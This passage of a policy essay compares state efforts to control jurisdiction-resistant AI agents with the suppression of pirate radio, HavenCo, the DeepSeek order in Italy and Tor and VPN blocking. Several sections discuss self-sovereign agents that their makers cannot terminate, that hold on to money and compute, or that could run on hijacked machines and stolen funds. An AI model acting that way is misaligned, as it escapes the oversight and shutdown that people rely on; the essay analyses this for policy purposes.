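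The obvious fix is to have courts in two different democracies each hold one half, so that the target state would need both to agree before it could trace an agent. He and colleagues expect countries with independent courts to refuse requests from countries without them, and the market for agents to split between these two groups. Services in the target state could then reject foreign credentials, and the police might treat having one as evidence against its owner.

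The charity can avoid most of this by registering itself but not its users. A court in its home country could then find the director if the chatbot gave lethal advice, and no agency would hold a list of the patients who had asked about HIV. This works for a chatbot that only answers questions, but not for an activist whose own agent rents servers and makes payments, because the activist is both its user and its operator.

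### Are unstoppable agents inevitable?

The case against a ban relies heavily on Ball's claim that self-sovereign agents will arrive whatever governments do. Somebody may well release one, since Spore.fun's makers already cannot terminate the agents they launched. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in its report *Sovereign Agents*, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted in Hermes (2026), *Guilty On Two Counts*, an AI-written blog post). Even so, such agents may not become common.

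The July incident is weaker evidence than it seems. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* attributes the agents' alarming remarks to a program that kept prompting a language model, and notes that the model was reportedly tuned for cooperation, which could explain why the agents communicated. Ball can reply that an agent needs no secret plans to become hard to stop. Any capable agent with a long task has a reason to hold on to its money and computers, because losing them would end the task. But by his own account, the July agents did not try to copy themselves or rent other machines.

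Running costs are one obstacle to agents supporting themselves, but Qu and colleagues write that these costs are falling rapidly, with one system reported to need only about a dollar an hour. They also note a lack of tests that compare what an agent earns with what it spends. They found that most of the partly self-sovereign agents so far depend on one source of income, usually a novelty cryptocurrency, and that a change in a platform's rules could ruin them. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on agents being unable to cover their costs for much longer.

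Even if some agents are bound to appear, the law can affect how many there are. Qu and colleagues write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", but prevalence is most of what a law can realistically change. Laws against theft are worth having even though theft continues. Qu and colleagues answer that a few agents could do great damage, as early botnets did. That is a good reason to prepare for them, but it supports strict enforcement at least as well as it supports tolerance.

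A ban would also depend on much the same firms as a blacklist, since both require hosts, payment services and online markets to recognise certain agents and refuse them. If these firms can shut out blacklisted agents, they can probably shut out banned ones. If they can't shut out blacklisted agents, Ball's system fails too. One advantage of his system over a ban is that it would give lawful agents a reason to register. The size of this advantage depends on how many self-sovereign agents would do honest work, and Ball says he is highly uncertain about that.

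## How states suppressed pirate radio, and what the AI equivalents are

The European campaign against pirate radio is the nearest precedent for cutting an AI system off from the firms that serve it. Pirate stations broadcast without a licence from ships and sea platforms, starting in 1958. Governments usually had no right to board the ships, so they prosecuted people on land who supplied the stations, worked for them or advertised on them. Most of the stations closed quickly, but Radio Caroline kept returning until 1990.

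### Why the ships were safe

In most of Europe in the 1950s, the state had a monopoly on broadcasting and allowed little or no advertising. The BBC played little of the pop music that young listeners wanted, so entrepreneurs went to sea to supply it. As many as 11 stations operated off northern Europe in the mid-1960s. Radio Caroline, the best known, began broadcasting from a ship off Suffolk in March 1964.

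Robertson (1982), in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, explains why pirate radio ships were hard to stop. Each state decides which ships may fly its flag. On the high seas, which then began three nautical miles from the British coast, only that state may normally board or arrest them. The main exceptions are for piracy, the slave trade and ships with no nationality. Radio pirates used no violence, so they were not pirates in law. Radio Caroline's organisers registered a ship in Panama, whose government had no obvious reason to stop pop music broadcasts to Britain.

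Britain had jurisdiction to prescribe rules for the stations because their broadcasts had substantial effects on its territory. It could not enforce those rules on board, but it could enforce them on land, where most of the stations' support was based. Radio Caroline had offices in Mayfair and got its supplies by boat from Harwich. Robertson argues that the advertising money almost had to come from the target state, because only firms that sold things there had reason to advertise.

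### From a ban without enforcement to a power of arrest

In 1959 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that regulates radio frequencies, banned broadcasting from ships, aircraft and "any other floating or airborne objects" outside national territory. The ITU had no power to enforce the ban and left enforcement to its members. The ban also didn't cover platforms that stand on the seabed, an omission Robertson calls "rather short-sighted". Several stations used abandoned British anti-aircraft forts in the Thames Estuary, and a Dutch company built a tower for Radio and TV Noordzee just outside Dutch waters.

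In 1964 Britain brought the estuary forts inside its territorial waters by measuring those waters from lines drawn across the mouths of bays, as a recent treaty allowed. Roy Bates, a former army major, was running a radio station from one of the forts, Knock John. In November 1966 the authorities removed him and a court convicted him of illegal broadcasting, according to The Avery Review.

The Dutch government passed a law claiming authority over platforms on the seabed off its coast. It reasoned that the high seas should not be without law, and that the nearest state had the best claim to apply its own. Dutch officials then landed on the Noordzee tower and shut down the transmitter. No other government protested, but none had much reason to, since the owners were Dutch.

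Neither method worked against a foreign ship. In 1965 the members of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation, adopted an agreement aimed at the ships' helpers. Each country that joined had to punish its own nationals, and anyone on its territory, for running a station at sea or knowingly helping one. The agreement listed five kinds of help:

- providing or repairing equipment
- providing supplies
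- transporting people or goods
- ordering or producing material to broadcast, including advertisements
- providing advertising services

Governments could already do all this under international law. Robertson thinks the agreement mattered because it committed them to act together, so that a station could not move its supply boats to another country. The Nordic countries had already passed matching laws under which each treated the others' citizens as its own. Even so, the Swedish station Radio Syd kept returning to the air after a court sent its director to prison.

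Britain carried out the agreement through the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, which came into force in August 1967. British subjects could no longer work for an offshore station, and nobody in Britain could supply one or advertise on it. The Isle of Man, where Caroline's northern ship had its supply base, rejected the law, but the British government imposed it anyway.

Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, went much further. If people in a state can receive an unauthorised broadcast from the high seas, that state may arrest those responsible, seize their equipment and prosecute them. Nine European countries proposed the rule in 1974, and it passed almost without discussion. Robertson calls it "an exercise in overkill". He thinks the measures on land had already worked, and that making an exception to the flag state's authority for so small a problem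 could lead to more exceptions.

### How Radio Caroline went on

Radio London, Caroline's main rival, closed just before the British Act took effect. Several smaller stations also closed because they lacked the money to move abroad. Caroline moved its supply operation to the Netherlands, which had acted against the Noordzee tower but did not outlaw broadcasting from ships until 1974.

The move kept Caroline on the air for less than seven months. In March 1968 a salvage company towed both its ships to Amsterdam because Caroline had not paid the Dutch firm that supplied them. No government ordered the towing, but the British Act probably led to the debt by making it a crime for Caroline's main customers to pay the station.

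Caroline returned in 1972 and survived partly by selling airtime to Dutch-language pop stations and, later, to American evangelists. When the Dutch ban took effect, it moved its headquarters to Spain, and small boats secretly supplied the ship from four countries. Caroline also mixed dummy advertisements with genuine ones so that prosecutors could not tell who had paid. The ship sank in a storm in March 1980, and the station returned with a larger one in 1983. Robertson, writing in 1982, had treated the sinking as the end of the station.

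Dutch officials raided that ship in August 1989 and removed or damaged much of its equipment. They argued that its Panamanian registration had lapsed, so no flag protected it. The crew got a weak signal back on the air but ran out of fuel and supplies in November 1990. A British law that let officials board foreign ships at sea took effect a few weeks later.

Radio Caroline and the BBC gave different estimates of the pirates' audience, and each had a reason to favour its own. A survey that Caroline commissioned in 1966 put the audiences of Caroline and Radio London at more than eight million each. The BBC claimed that all the pirates together had an audience about a quarter the size of its Light Programme's and less than half the size of its Home Service's. Even by the BBC's estimate, the audience was large for a few stations that were mostly less than three years old.

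Listeners got much of what they wanted. About six weeks after the Act took effect, the BBC launched Radio 1, a pop station modelled largely on Radio London, and hired many of the pirates' disc jockeys. Licensed commercial stations followed in 1973. Caroline has had a licence for part of eastern England since 2017.

Robertson thinks the established broadcasters could have put the pirates out of business within weeks by copying their programmes. Caroline's history suggests he was partly right. It survived the launch of Radio 1, but in the 1970s it had a smaller audience and played mainly rock albums, which Radio 1 neglected. A government that objects to the charity's chatbot could likewise offer a good medical chatbot. This would work if the government is concerned about unqualified advice, but not if it wants to keep people from learning about contraception, because its chatbot would have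 to teach them about it to compete.

### Interference or monopoly

The British government justified the 1967 Act by saying that the pirates interfered with foreign stations and emergency shipping channels, broke international agreements and paid no royalties. Robertson believes that governments mostly feared for their broadcasting monopolies. His best evidence is a count from May 1967, when 315 of Europe's 521 medium-wave stations and 9 of its 26 long-wave stations were operating outside the agreed frequency plan. Governments tolerated all of these stations, so they probably weren't acting against a few ships just to keep the airwaves orderly. The pirates also had to stay within the ordinary broadcasting band, because their listeners' radios could receive nothing else.

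The count does not show that the pirates were harmless, since interference was reported from as far away as Poland and Yugoslavia. A government can also negotiate with a neighbour over a transmitter that causes interference, but it has nobody to negotiate with when a ship's owners can change the ship's flag. Still, if interference had been the main concern, governments could have offered the pirates licences on clear frequencies. Britain did not license commercial stations on land until 1973, and Robertson's explanation fits that delay better.

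Governments cooperated against pirate radio partly because most of them had a broadcasting monopoly to protect, so each gained from helping the others. They may be slower to act together against an AI system that threatens only one of them.

### HavenCo

After his conviction, Bates occupied another fort, Roughs Tower, about seven miles from the coast and outside even the redrawn boundary. The 1967 Act would have made it a crime for British disc jockeys to work there, and his station closed for lack of staff and money, according to The Avery Review. Bates declared the fort an independent country, the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 a British court dismissed firearms charges against him because the fort was outside British waters. The judge decided only that Parliament had not extended the firearms law that far, and thought it could have, according to *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*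 (Grimmelmann, 2012). Sealand's supporters nevertheless treat the ruling as recognition.

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs opened HavenCo on the fort as a data haven, a place to store data that other countries' laws forbid. The company banned spam and child pornography but promised to host almost anything else beyond the reach of any court. One forecast put its third-year revenue at up to $65 million, but it ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

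HavenCo's support chain failed without any government attacking it. Its fibre-optic provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link HavenCo used instead was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

Few customers needed HavenCo's hosting on Sealand. A company that stored its email there still had to produce the messages if a court at home ordered it to. Gambling firms had to set up companies in the countries where they took payments, and then usually rented servers there too. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks". Professional criminals didn't need HavenCo either, since they could rent servers with stolen credit cards or take over other people's computers. Grimmelmann names one publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, and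 found that it had since moved to a host in Arkansas, where American free-speech law gave it enough protection.

Sealand itself brought the company down. In 2002 the Bates family refused a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing trouble with Britain and the United States, and then took control of HavenCo. Lackey says the family broke the takeover agreement and owes him $220,000, but Bates's son Michael disputes his account. Lackey could have looked for a foreign court to hear his claim, but HavenCo had built its business on the idea that no foreign court could rule against Sealand.

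Grimmelmann therefore concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law but from too little". Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, who wrote about the case earlier, put more weight on governments' power over banks and other intermediaries. The accounts are compatible, because dependence on banks helps explain why so few customers came, and the lack of law explains why the founders couldn't keep the company. The Tibetan example is encouraging for the charity. A host in a country with good courts and strong free-speech law can protect a chatbot from its target state, and the charity can sue there if the host breaks its contract.

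### The support chain of an AI system

The table compares Radio Caroline's support chain with those of two versions of the charity's chatbot.

| What it needs | Radio Caroline | Chatbot on rented servers | Model on the nurse's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A ship and transmitters | AI chips in a data centre | A laptop she already owns |
| Upkeep | Boats bringing fuel and food | A hosting company | Electricity |
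| Money | Advertisers | Donors, banks and payment services | Almost none |
| A way to reach people | Listeners' own radios | Internet providers, perhaps app stores | Nothing |
| Skilled people | Disc jockeys and engineers | Maintainers | Nobody, until she wants an update |

Chips matter most to someone who trains or runs large models. A government can slow such a project by controlling chip sales, but the charity runs an existing model and can rent the few chips it needs. A hosting company is easier to pressure, as long as it has staff or property in the target state.

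Cutting off payments would hurt the charity less than it would have hurt HavenCo's gambling customers, who couldn't operate without banks. The target state could make donating a crime, but this would have little effect if the donors live abroad.

App stores give governments a point of control they lacked with radio, because pirate listeners already owned receivers and needed nobody's permission to use them. China used this control when it had Apple remove Maple AI. A chatbot that runs on a website doesn't need an app store, but the target state can still order internet providers to block it.

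A programmer from the target state who maintains the chatbot from abroad may be breaking the law at home, as British disc jockeys on pirate stations did after 1967. She may never be able to visit her family, or the police may threaten them. The charity could recruit only people without such ties, but it would lose many people who know the language and the local hospitals.

This strategy depends on how many governments join in. When Britain acted in 1967, Caroline needed only one nearby country that would still let it buy supplies. The charity already has such a country in its home state. A target state would struggle to persuade democracies to cut off a chatbot for explaining contraception, but it would get more help against one that coached fraudsters. When enforcement relies on other governments, they can choose which orders to support. This weakens the critics' argument that a system built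 to escape enforcement defeats just and unjust orders equally. But governments can also choose badly, as when European governments worked together to silence stations whose main offence, if Robertson is right, was competing with the governments' own.

### When the provider says the law does not apply

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they kept it. According to the Garante (2025), the companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

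News reports such as Associated Press' *Italy blocks access to the Chinese AI application DeepSeek* (2025) described Italy's order against DeepSeek as a block. But Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek* reported that the service was still available after the order and that nobody yet knew how Italy would enforce it. When the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI itself withdrew the product from Italy while it dealt with the complaints.

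DeepSeek's legal argument was weak, because Italians were using its chatbot and European data law covers many foreign companies that serve people in the EU. But in practice its position was closer to that of a ship under a Panamanian flag. The order also covered only what the companies did with people's data. DeepSeek publishes its models, and people who run a copy on their own computers send the companies no data.

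The EU has since gained stronger powers over the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the rules for these developers had applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them, from 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, its AI Office can now demand information, examine a model, and require a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will normally try talks first.

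The Next Web reports that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The AI Act exempts most freely licensed open models from the requirement to appoint a representative. The representative gives regulators someone they can reach inside the EU, as if Britain could have required every pirate station to open a London office. A company that refused to appoint one would at least have broken a clear rule, and the EU could respond by restricting its access to the market.

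That threat should work on companies that earn a lot of money in Europe. It would have much less effect on a charity with no European income or property, as Ofcom has found with the small foreign websites that ignore its fines. A recall also cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Article 109 applies to radio and television broadcasts meant for the general public. It does not cover a data centre on a ship, because a chatbot sends each answer to the person who asked. On the high seas, normally only the flag state could act against such a ship, as with Radio Caroline in the 1960s.

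The gap for platforms is much smaller than it was in the 1960s. The Law of the Sea Convention gives a coastal state the exclusive right to authorise and regulate structures used for economic purposes within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Robertson thinks this includes a platform used for broadcasting, and a commercial data centre seems to fit at least as well. A floating data centre anchored in the same waters is a less certain case, because it may count as a ship. The coastal state is also not always the target state, since a platform off the charity's own coast would be regulated by the charity's own government.

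Robertson saw the satellite that broadcasts directly to homes as the "pirate radio ship of the 1980's". The legal comparison still works fairly well for an orbital data centre, because the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, much as a flag state does over a ship.

Data centres at sea and in orbit both need support from land. One at sea needs a cable or satellite link, spare parts and repair crews. One in orbit needs a launch company, radio frequencies and usually ground stations. Each of these involves people or property in some country, so a government can use the strategy of 1967 wherever it has authority or allies. HavenCo's experience suggests that the communications link is likely to be a weak point even if no government attacks it.

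### A model that needs no further help

The AI system on the nurse's laptop needs hardly any outside support that a state could cut off. When Radio Caroline's ship sank in 1980, every listener lost the station at once, but the nurse's copy would keep working even if the charity closed. Her government could block her updates, but it would have to find her to stop the copy from running.

A self-sovereign agent is much more like Radio Caroline, because it has to keep buying computing power and finding people who will pay it. The support-chain strategy should therefore work better against such an agent than against the nurse's copy.

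Threatening suppliers would not work against an agent that stole what it needed. Radio Caroline depended on suppliers who wanted payment, and it lost its ships when it failed to pay them. An agent that ran on hijacked computers and stolen money would have no willing suppliers. Police would have to find and secure the machines one by one, and the agent might take over new ones in the meantime.

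## How Tor and VPNs have fared against laws and blocking

A government that cannot reach a foreign AI system or its suppliers can still try to stop its own people from using the system. Governments have long tried this with Tor and VPNs, which let users get around national blocks. Short of shutting down the internet, no government has kept every determined user off these tools for long. But governments can make the tools slow, risky or hard to find, and many people then don't use them.

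### Why a navy network had to admit everyone

In the mid-1990s, Paul Syverson, Michael Reed and David Goldschlag at the US Naval Research Laboratory began work on "onion routing", the idea behind Tor. Encryption already hid the contents of an official's messages, but not the fact that a computer in a foreign hotel was connecting to a navy server. Syverson later built Tor with Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, and the network started running in 2002. The laboratory released the code under a free licence in 2004, and a non-profit, the Tor Project, has maintained it since 2006.

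A network for officials alone would have defeated its own purpose, because the operator of any website could tell that a visitor arriving from it was an official. If 4,950 other people join 50 officials on the network and everyone is equally active, the chance that a given visitor is an official falls from 100 to 1 per cent. The newcomers also need varied reasons for using the network, because if all 5,000 users were soldiers, the operator would still know that the visitor was a soldier.

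This openness is the clearest source of Tor's dual use. Suppose 250 of the newcomers are fraudsters. The officials don't need them for cover, since without them the 50 officials would still be only about 1.05 per cent of the remaining 4,750 users. But to remove the fraudsters, someone would have to find out who the users are or what they are doing, and then the officials would lose their cover along with everyone else. So the fraudsters stay. Only a small minority of Tor's actual users seem to visit illegal sites.

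A Tor user also needs many other Tor users nearby to stay anonymous. If a town has only three, a dissident among them could be found in the same way as a Harvard student who sent bomb threats through Tor in December 2013 to get out of an exam. The university could see who had recently used Tor on its wireless network, so investigators did not need to trace the messages back through the relays. The student confessed when the FBI questioned him.

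American agencies kept funding Tor after the navy released it. They supplied about 80 per cent of the Tor Project's $2 million budget in 2012, and about 35 per cent of roughly $7 million in the year to June 2024. One of them was the US Agency for Global Media, but the Trump administration has since ended its funding for Tor.

Funding Tor did not give the government a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The Tor Project has promised never to build one, and outsiders can check the code because it is public. A backdoor for the FBI would also be a target for Chinese intelligence. Police have caught Tor users by other means. In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a site for images of child abuse, ran it for about two weeks and sent visitors code that revealed their real internet addresses. Without a backdoor, such investigations are slower and more expensive but still possible.

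### What governments do to these tools

The simplest measure is to block the addresses of a tool's servers. FIPR (2026), a British research foundation for information policy, explains that internet providers could block all of Tor's relays because Tor publishes a list of them. Tor responded with entry points that are not on the list, and with Snowflake, which lets volunteers share their internet connections with people in countries that block the relays.

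Blocking a tool's IP addresses does the most collateral damage when the tool shares them with other services. In April 2018, Russia blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google to stop the messaging app Telegram. Shops and other businesses lost service, but Telegram mostly kept working, and the government lifted the ban two years later.

A filter can instead look for patterns in the traffic, such as the size and order of the pieces of data, without reading the contents. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), Mingshi Wu and colleagues studied one such filter, which exempted traffic that looked like common kinds of internet use and blocked much of the rest. They estimated that it would wrongly block about 0.6 per cent of normal traffic if China applied it to everything, which would break a great many ordinary connections every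 day. China applied it only to certain foreign data centres, and there to only about a quarter of the connections.

Other measures target companies and people. A government can have app stores remove VPNs, as China did in 2017, when Apple removed 674 VPN apps. It can license providers on condition that they block or record what it wants. India, a democracy, ordered VPN companies in 2022 to keep customers' names and addresses for five years, and several large ones removed their Indian servers instead of complying. A government can also punish sellers, advertisers or users. Brazil has made VPN use an "aggravating factor" in crimes, according to Fight for the Future's campaign page *Defend VPNs from government bans!*

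### China, Russia and Iran

China combines all of these measures and has had the most success. Companies can lease approved international connections, which lets the government block unapproved ones without cutting off foreign trade. The government punishes sellers more harshly than users, who usually receive a warning or a small fine if caught. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced a man to five and a half years in prison for running a VPN business.

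The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that this kind of censorship works through friction. People can get around the firewall, but most don't try because it takes time and money, and because Chinese apps already meet most of their needs. On this account, the government can tolerate the few who do get through. They tend to be richer and better educated than other people, so a chatbot that relied on VPNs might miss the patients with the least access to a doctor.

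Russia started later and relied at first on VPN companies' cooperation. A 2017 law required them to block the sites on the government's blacklist. In 2019 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, demanded this of ten services, and only the Russian company Kaspersky's agreed. The government then turned to filtering equipment in internet providers' networks. It blocked Tor in December 2021, banned the promotion of VPNs in 2024 and, by its own count, had blocked 258 VPN services by October 2025. Yet in a survey that year by the independent Levada Center, about a third of Russians said they used a VPN at least sometimes.

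In October 2026 Kommersant's *Власти собирались выявлять VPN-сервисы с помощью ИИ* (2026) reported that the digital ministry had proposed using AI to block 95 per cent of VPN services. A draft of the national plan for adopting AI by 2030 included the same measure, and would also have had AI analyse the signs of 70 per cent of the VPN services that Russia blocks. The ministry told the newspaper that the current version of the plan contains no such measures. A source said that government bodies had suggested various measures for the plan and that some might never happen.

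The technology remained after the target disappeared from the roadmap, and Amir (2026), in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs*, pointed out that the filter has separate funding. In November, Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had built a machine-learning filter for 2.27 billion roubles, or about $27 million. It runs on a Russian-made model and supplements the existing equipment. The federal budget sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over the next three years.

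Nobody has published results for the new filter, and experts warned in October that such models could block legitimate traffic by mistake. Meeting the abandoned target would not necessarily have cut off the same share of users. If the state blocks 95 of 100 services, users can move to the other five. How many people lose access depends on how easily they can find the remaining services and whether those services can handle the extra traffic.

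Iran banned the use of unlicensed VPNs in February 2024, but they remained in everyday use until the authorities cut off nearly the whole internet in 2026. A government that resorts to this in effect admits that its filters failed, and it also loses the use of the internet for business.

Russia and Iran are now trying to reduce that cost. Hendrix reports that both have built domestic alternatives to the global internet and used shutdowns to push people onto them. Russia keeps a whitelist of state-backed sites that stay online during a shutdown, including Max, a messaging app that Freedom House says is full of surveillance features. A whitelist is much harder to get around than a blacklist because it blocks a new VPN server from the start, before anybody has noticed it. FIPR writes that authoritarian governments' attempts to block Tor have been "largely unsuccessful" over many years. That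 is a fair summary of blacklists, but it may not hold for a country willing to allow only approved sites.

### Age checks and VPNs in democracies

In democracies, VPNs have become an issue through child-safety laws. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material, but users can often avoid the checks by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. Daily use of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million people when the rule began, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures in BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the new users were children.

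Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) records that the UK government first warned that services promoting VPNs as a way past age checks could face enforcement action. The House of Lords went further on 21 January 2026, voting 207 to 159 for a ban on VPNs for children, according to Tom's Guide's *UK Lords vote to ban VPNs for children*. TechRadar's *UK government targets VPNs in new online safety consultation* reports that Labour peers had asked the house to wait for a public consultation, but others argued that the time for deliberation was over.

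The amendment to the UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* gave ministers 12 months to ban the supply of VPN services to children in the UK. The regulations had to cover any provider that marketed its service to people in the UK or was likely to, and had to include monitoring and enforcement. They could also require providers to check the age of "any person seeking to access its service in or from the UK", so adults would have had to prove their age too.

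In February the UK government said it might restrict children's use of VPNs, according to TechRadar's *UK government may 'age restrict or limit children’s VPN use'*. The Act that became law in April gave ministers wide powers to restrict online services by regulation. But in July the science and technology department (DSIT) announced, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs," in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to the consultation. Websites must instead take robust steps against children who evade the rules, and Ofcom will study how sites can detect VPN traffic. The government expects its ban on social media for under-16s to take effect in spring 2027 and will review the matter within a year of that. It has threatened further action if evasion becomes a serious problem.

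Other democracies have also put most of the burden on websites.

| Place | Rule or proposal | Who has to act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Lords' ban on VPNs for children | VPN providers | The government decided against it |
| Australia | "Reasonable steps" against workarounds such as VPNs | Adult sites and social media companies | The regulator is assessing compliance |
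| Utah | Possible liability when minors use VPNs to avoid age checks | Adult sites | Took effect in 2026 |
| Wisconsin | A VPN ban in an age-check bill | Adult sites | Legislators dropped it |
| Michigan | A ban on tools for getting round filters | Internet providers and sellers | Pending |

Australia's regulator, eSafety, says that nine in ten of the adult sites Australians visit most now check ages, and that it will look at whether the sites let users get round the checks with VPNs. The regulator's demand applies to the sites, and Australians can still use a VPN, but Techdirt, a technology blog, sees the move as an attack on privacy. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, in force since December 2025, has led companies to delete about five million accounts. Hendrix adds that many teenagers are getting round the ban, according to surveys.

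Fight for the Future says that Utah's law forces websites to monitor or block all suspected VPN traffic. The law could have this effect without ordering it, because a site cannot tell whether a VPN user is in Utah. To be safe from liability, a site must either check the age of every VPN user, wherever they live, or block them all. Utah's law could therefore affect people in many other states.

### The child-safety case and the privacy case

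Supporters of age limits on VPNs cite what children see online. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that most children had seen violent and misogynistic pornography, at an average age of 13. She had also read transcripts that police and psychologists supplied, in which children who had abused other children repeated language from what they had watched online.

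An age check may still be useful if an app can defeat it in a minute, though it then protects only children who haven't heard of the app. Few people think it is useless for shops to refuse to sell alcohol to children just because some get it from older friends. Parents cannot easily protect the others. In BMG Research's survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, carried out in May 2026 for the British government, 22 per cent of recent VPN users had parents who didn't know of any VPN in the household. Half of the children who had got past an age check came across harmful content afterwards. Among those who had also used a VPN, the figure was 64 per cent, though such children may be more determined to find it.

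The privacy argument against barring children from VPNs is that it can't be done without identifying adults. Someone hiding from a violent partner, or a journalist protecting a source, would have to show their face or an identity card to a service that is supposed to know as little as possible about them. Companies also lose such records, as the chat platform Discord did in 2025. VPNs also protect children. In the BMG survey, children's most common reason for using a VPN was to keep their activity private, which 30 per cent mentioned, and 81 per cent of child users said it made them feel safer. The NSPCC, Britain's leading charity against child abuse, told the government that a ban would remove these protections without making children "meaningfully safer".

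FIPR adds that a strict rule can increase the harm it is meant to prevent, because a determined teenager who cannot get into an adult site that obeys British law will go to one that ignores the law and hosts worse material. Some children also need a way past controls set by an adult who is harming them. The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), a trade body, predicts that VPN users will similarly move from reputable companies to services that exploit their data. Global Partners Digital's *Joint letter to the UK Government* (2026), which more than 20 organisations joined, argues that children need both safety and digital security.

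Some of these groups have a financial interest. Mozilla (2026), which sells a VPN, describes getting round restrictions as "a marginal reason" for using one, but in the BMG survey 22 per cent of children who had used a VPN gave access to age-restricted sites, apps or games as a reason. The NSPCC and FIPR have no such interest, and the NSPCC's opposition is especially significant because it supports strong protection for children.

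### Must VPN bans fail in a liberal state?

Jones (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* that closing every workaround to a VPN ban would require identity checks, network surveillance and control over people's devices that most liberal democracies would not accept. One of Jones's interviewees, who works for a cryptocurrency wallet company, says that even China struggles to enforce its bans, and Britain and the American states have far less control over their networks.

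This is convincing if the aim is to stop everyone, but most laws succeed without doing that. A liberal government could order app stores to remove unapproved VPNs, stop banks from handling the subscriptions and ban the advertising, without inspecting anyone's traffic. A computer science student would still have a VPN the same evening, but a curious 12-year-old might not. Carl Dong, who runs a VPN company, told Jones that anyone can set up a private VPN in ten minutes for $4, but also predicted that a ban would push "casual users" towards free and untrustworthy services. If he is right, a ban would change what casual users do, though not for the better.

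FIPR makes a similar mistake when it concludes that restricting VPNs is "essentially pointless" because Tor exists. Tor is free and fairly easy to use, so a motivated teenager would probably switch to it. But FIPR itself says that almost any age check will stop people who are merely curious, while almost none will stop the highly motivated, so a modest barrier can still deter the curious.

The better argument against a ban in Britain is that children have easier ways round the checks. In the BMG survey, 39 per cent of children had got past at least one check. Of all children, 24 per cent had succeeded by pretending to be someone else, often just by entering a false date of birth, while 10 per cent had used a tool to change their apparent location. Even a perfect VPN ban would not have stopped most of this. It would also miss many families, since 43 per cent of child VPN users said a parent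 paid for the service.

These proportions could change as sites replace weak age checks with harder ones, which will give more children a reason to try a VPN. More than half of the children had encountered a tick box or a request for their date of birth, but only 26 per cent had encountered a check that estimates age from a face. Among children who had got past checks, 44 per cent said harder checks would deter them, making this the most common answer. The next most common were a permanent account ban and a message to their parents, and sites can use all three measures without restricting VPNs.

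Liberal states could probably deter many people from using VPNs, but have mostly chosen not to because of the harm it would do to everyone else. The charity should not assume that choice is permanent. The British government has kept the option of further action, and if it built a system of approved VPNs to protect children, a later government could use that system for other purposes.

### A chatbot behind the same tools

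The charity's chatbot would have the same strengths and weaknesses if people reached it through Tor or a VPN. If the target state deterred nine patients in ten, the chatbot would fail most of the people it was built for, although one nurse who got through could pass answers on to others. Interruptions would also matter more for a patient with a question about a dose, who needs the connection to work that day, than for a whistleblower, who may need only one good connection to send a document. But written answers take up little data, so Tor's low speed would not be much of an obstacle.

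The navy's reasoning about crowds applies here too. If the charity made a tool that carried traffic only to its chatbot, everyone the police caught with it would be a suspect. A VPN that businesses, students and football fans also use gives a patient an innocent explanation for having it. The state also has more reason not to block such a VPN, because doing so would disrupt its other users, though China has shown that a government can reduce that disruption by licensing connections for companies.

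Anonymous access is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a website, because each answer costs money to compute. A hostile government could flood a free service with questions until the charity ran out of money. The usual defence is to limit each user, but the charity would not know which questions came from the same person. Anonymous credentials might help. FIPR describes them as cryptographic proofs that someone is eligible for a service, which reveal nothing else and cannot be linked from one visit to the next. However, people sell and lend such credentials, and somebody has to decide who gets one.

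AI will probably help engineers find new ways around filters and help governments build better filters. A tool that the state blocks after a few months may still do lasting good if people use it to download a model before then.

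## What studies of radio, VPNs and Tor show about benefits and harms

Supporters and critics of jurisdiction-resistant AI systems have mostly used examples to argue about whether such systems would do more good than harm, but this is partly a question of fact. Researchers who measured the effects of older ways of getting information across borders found that foreign radio, foreign television and uncensored internet access changed what some people knew, believed and did. But many people with access never looked for banned information, and some of the changes were for the worse. Estimates of the harmful share of Tor use range from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

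### Free VPNs for students in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the charity's plan. It involved 1,800 university students in Beijing, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. The researchers gave randomly chosen students 18 months of free access to a tool for getting past the national firewall. Because of the random assignment, later differences between the groups should reflect the tool and not the students' earlier interest in politics.

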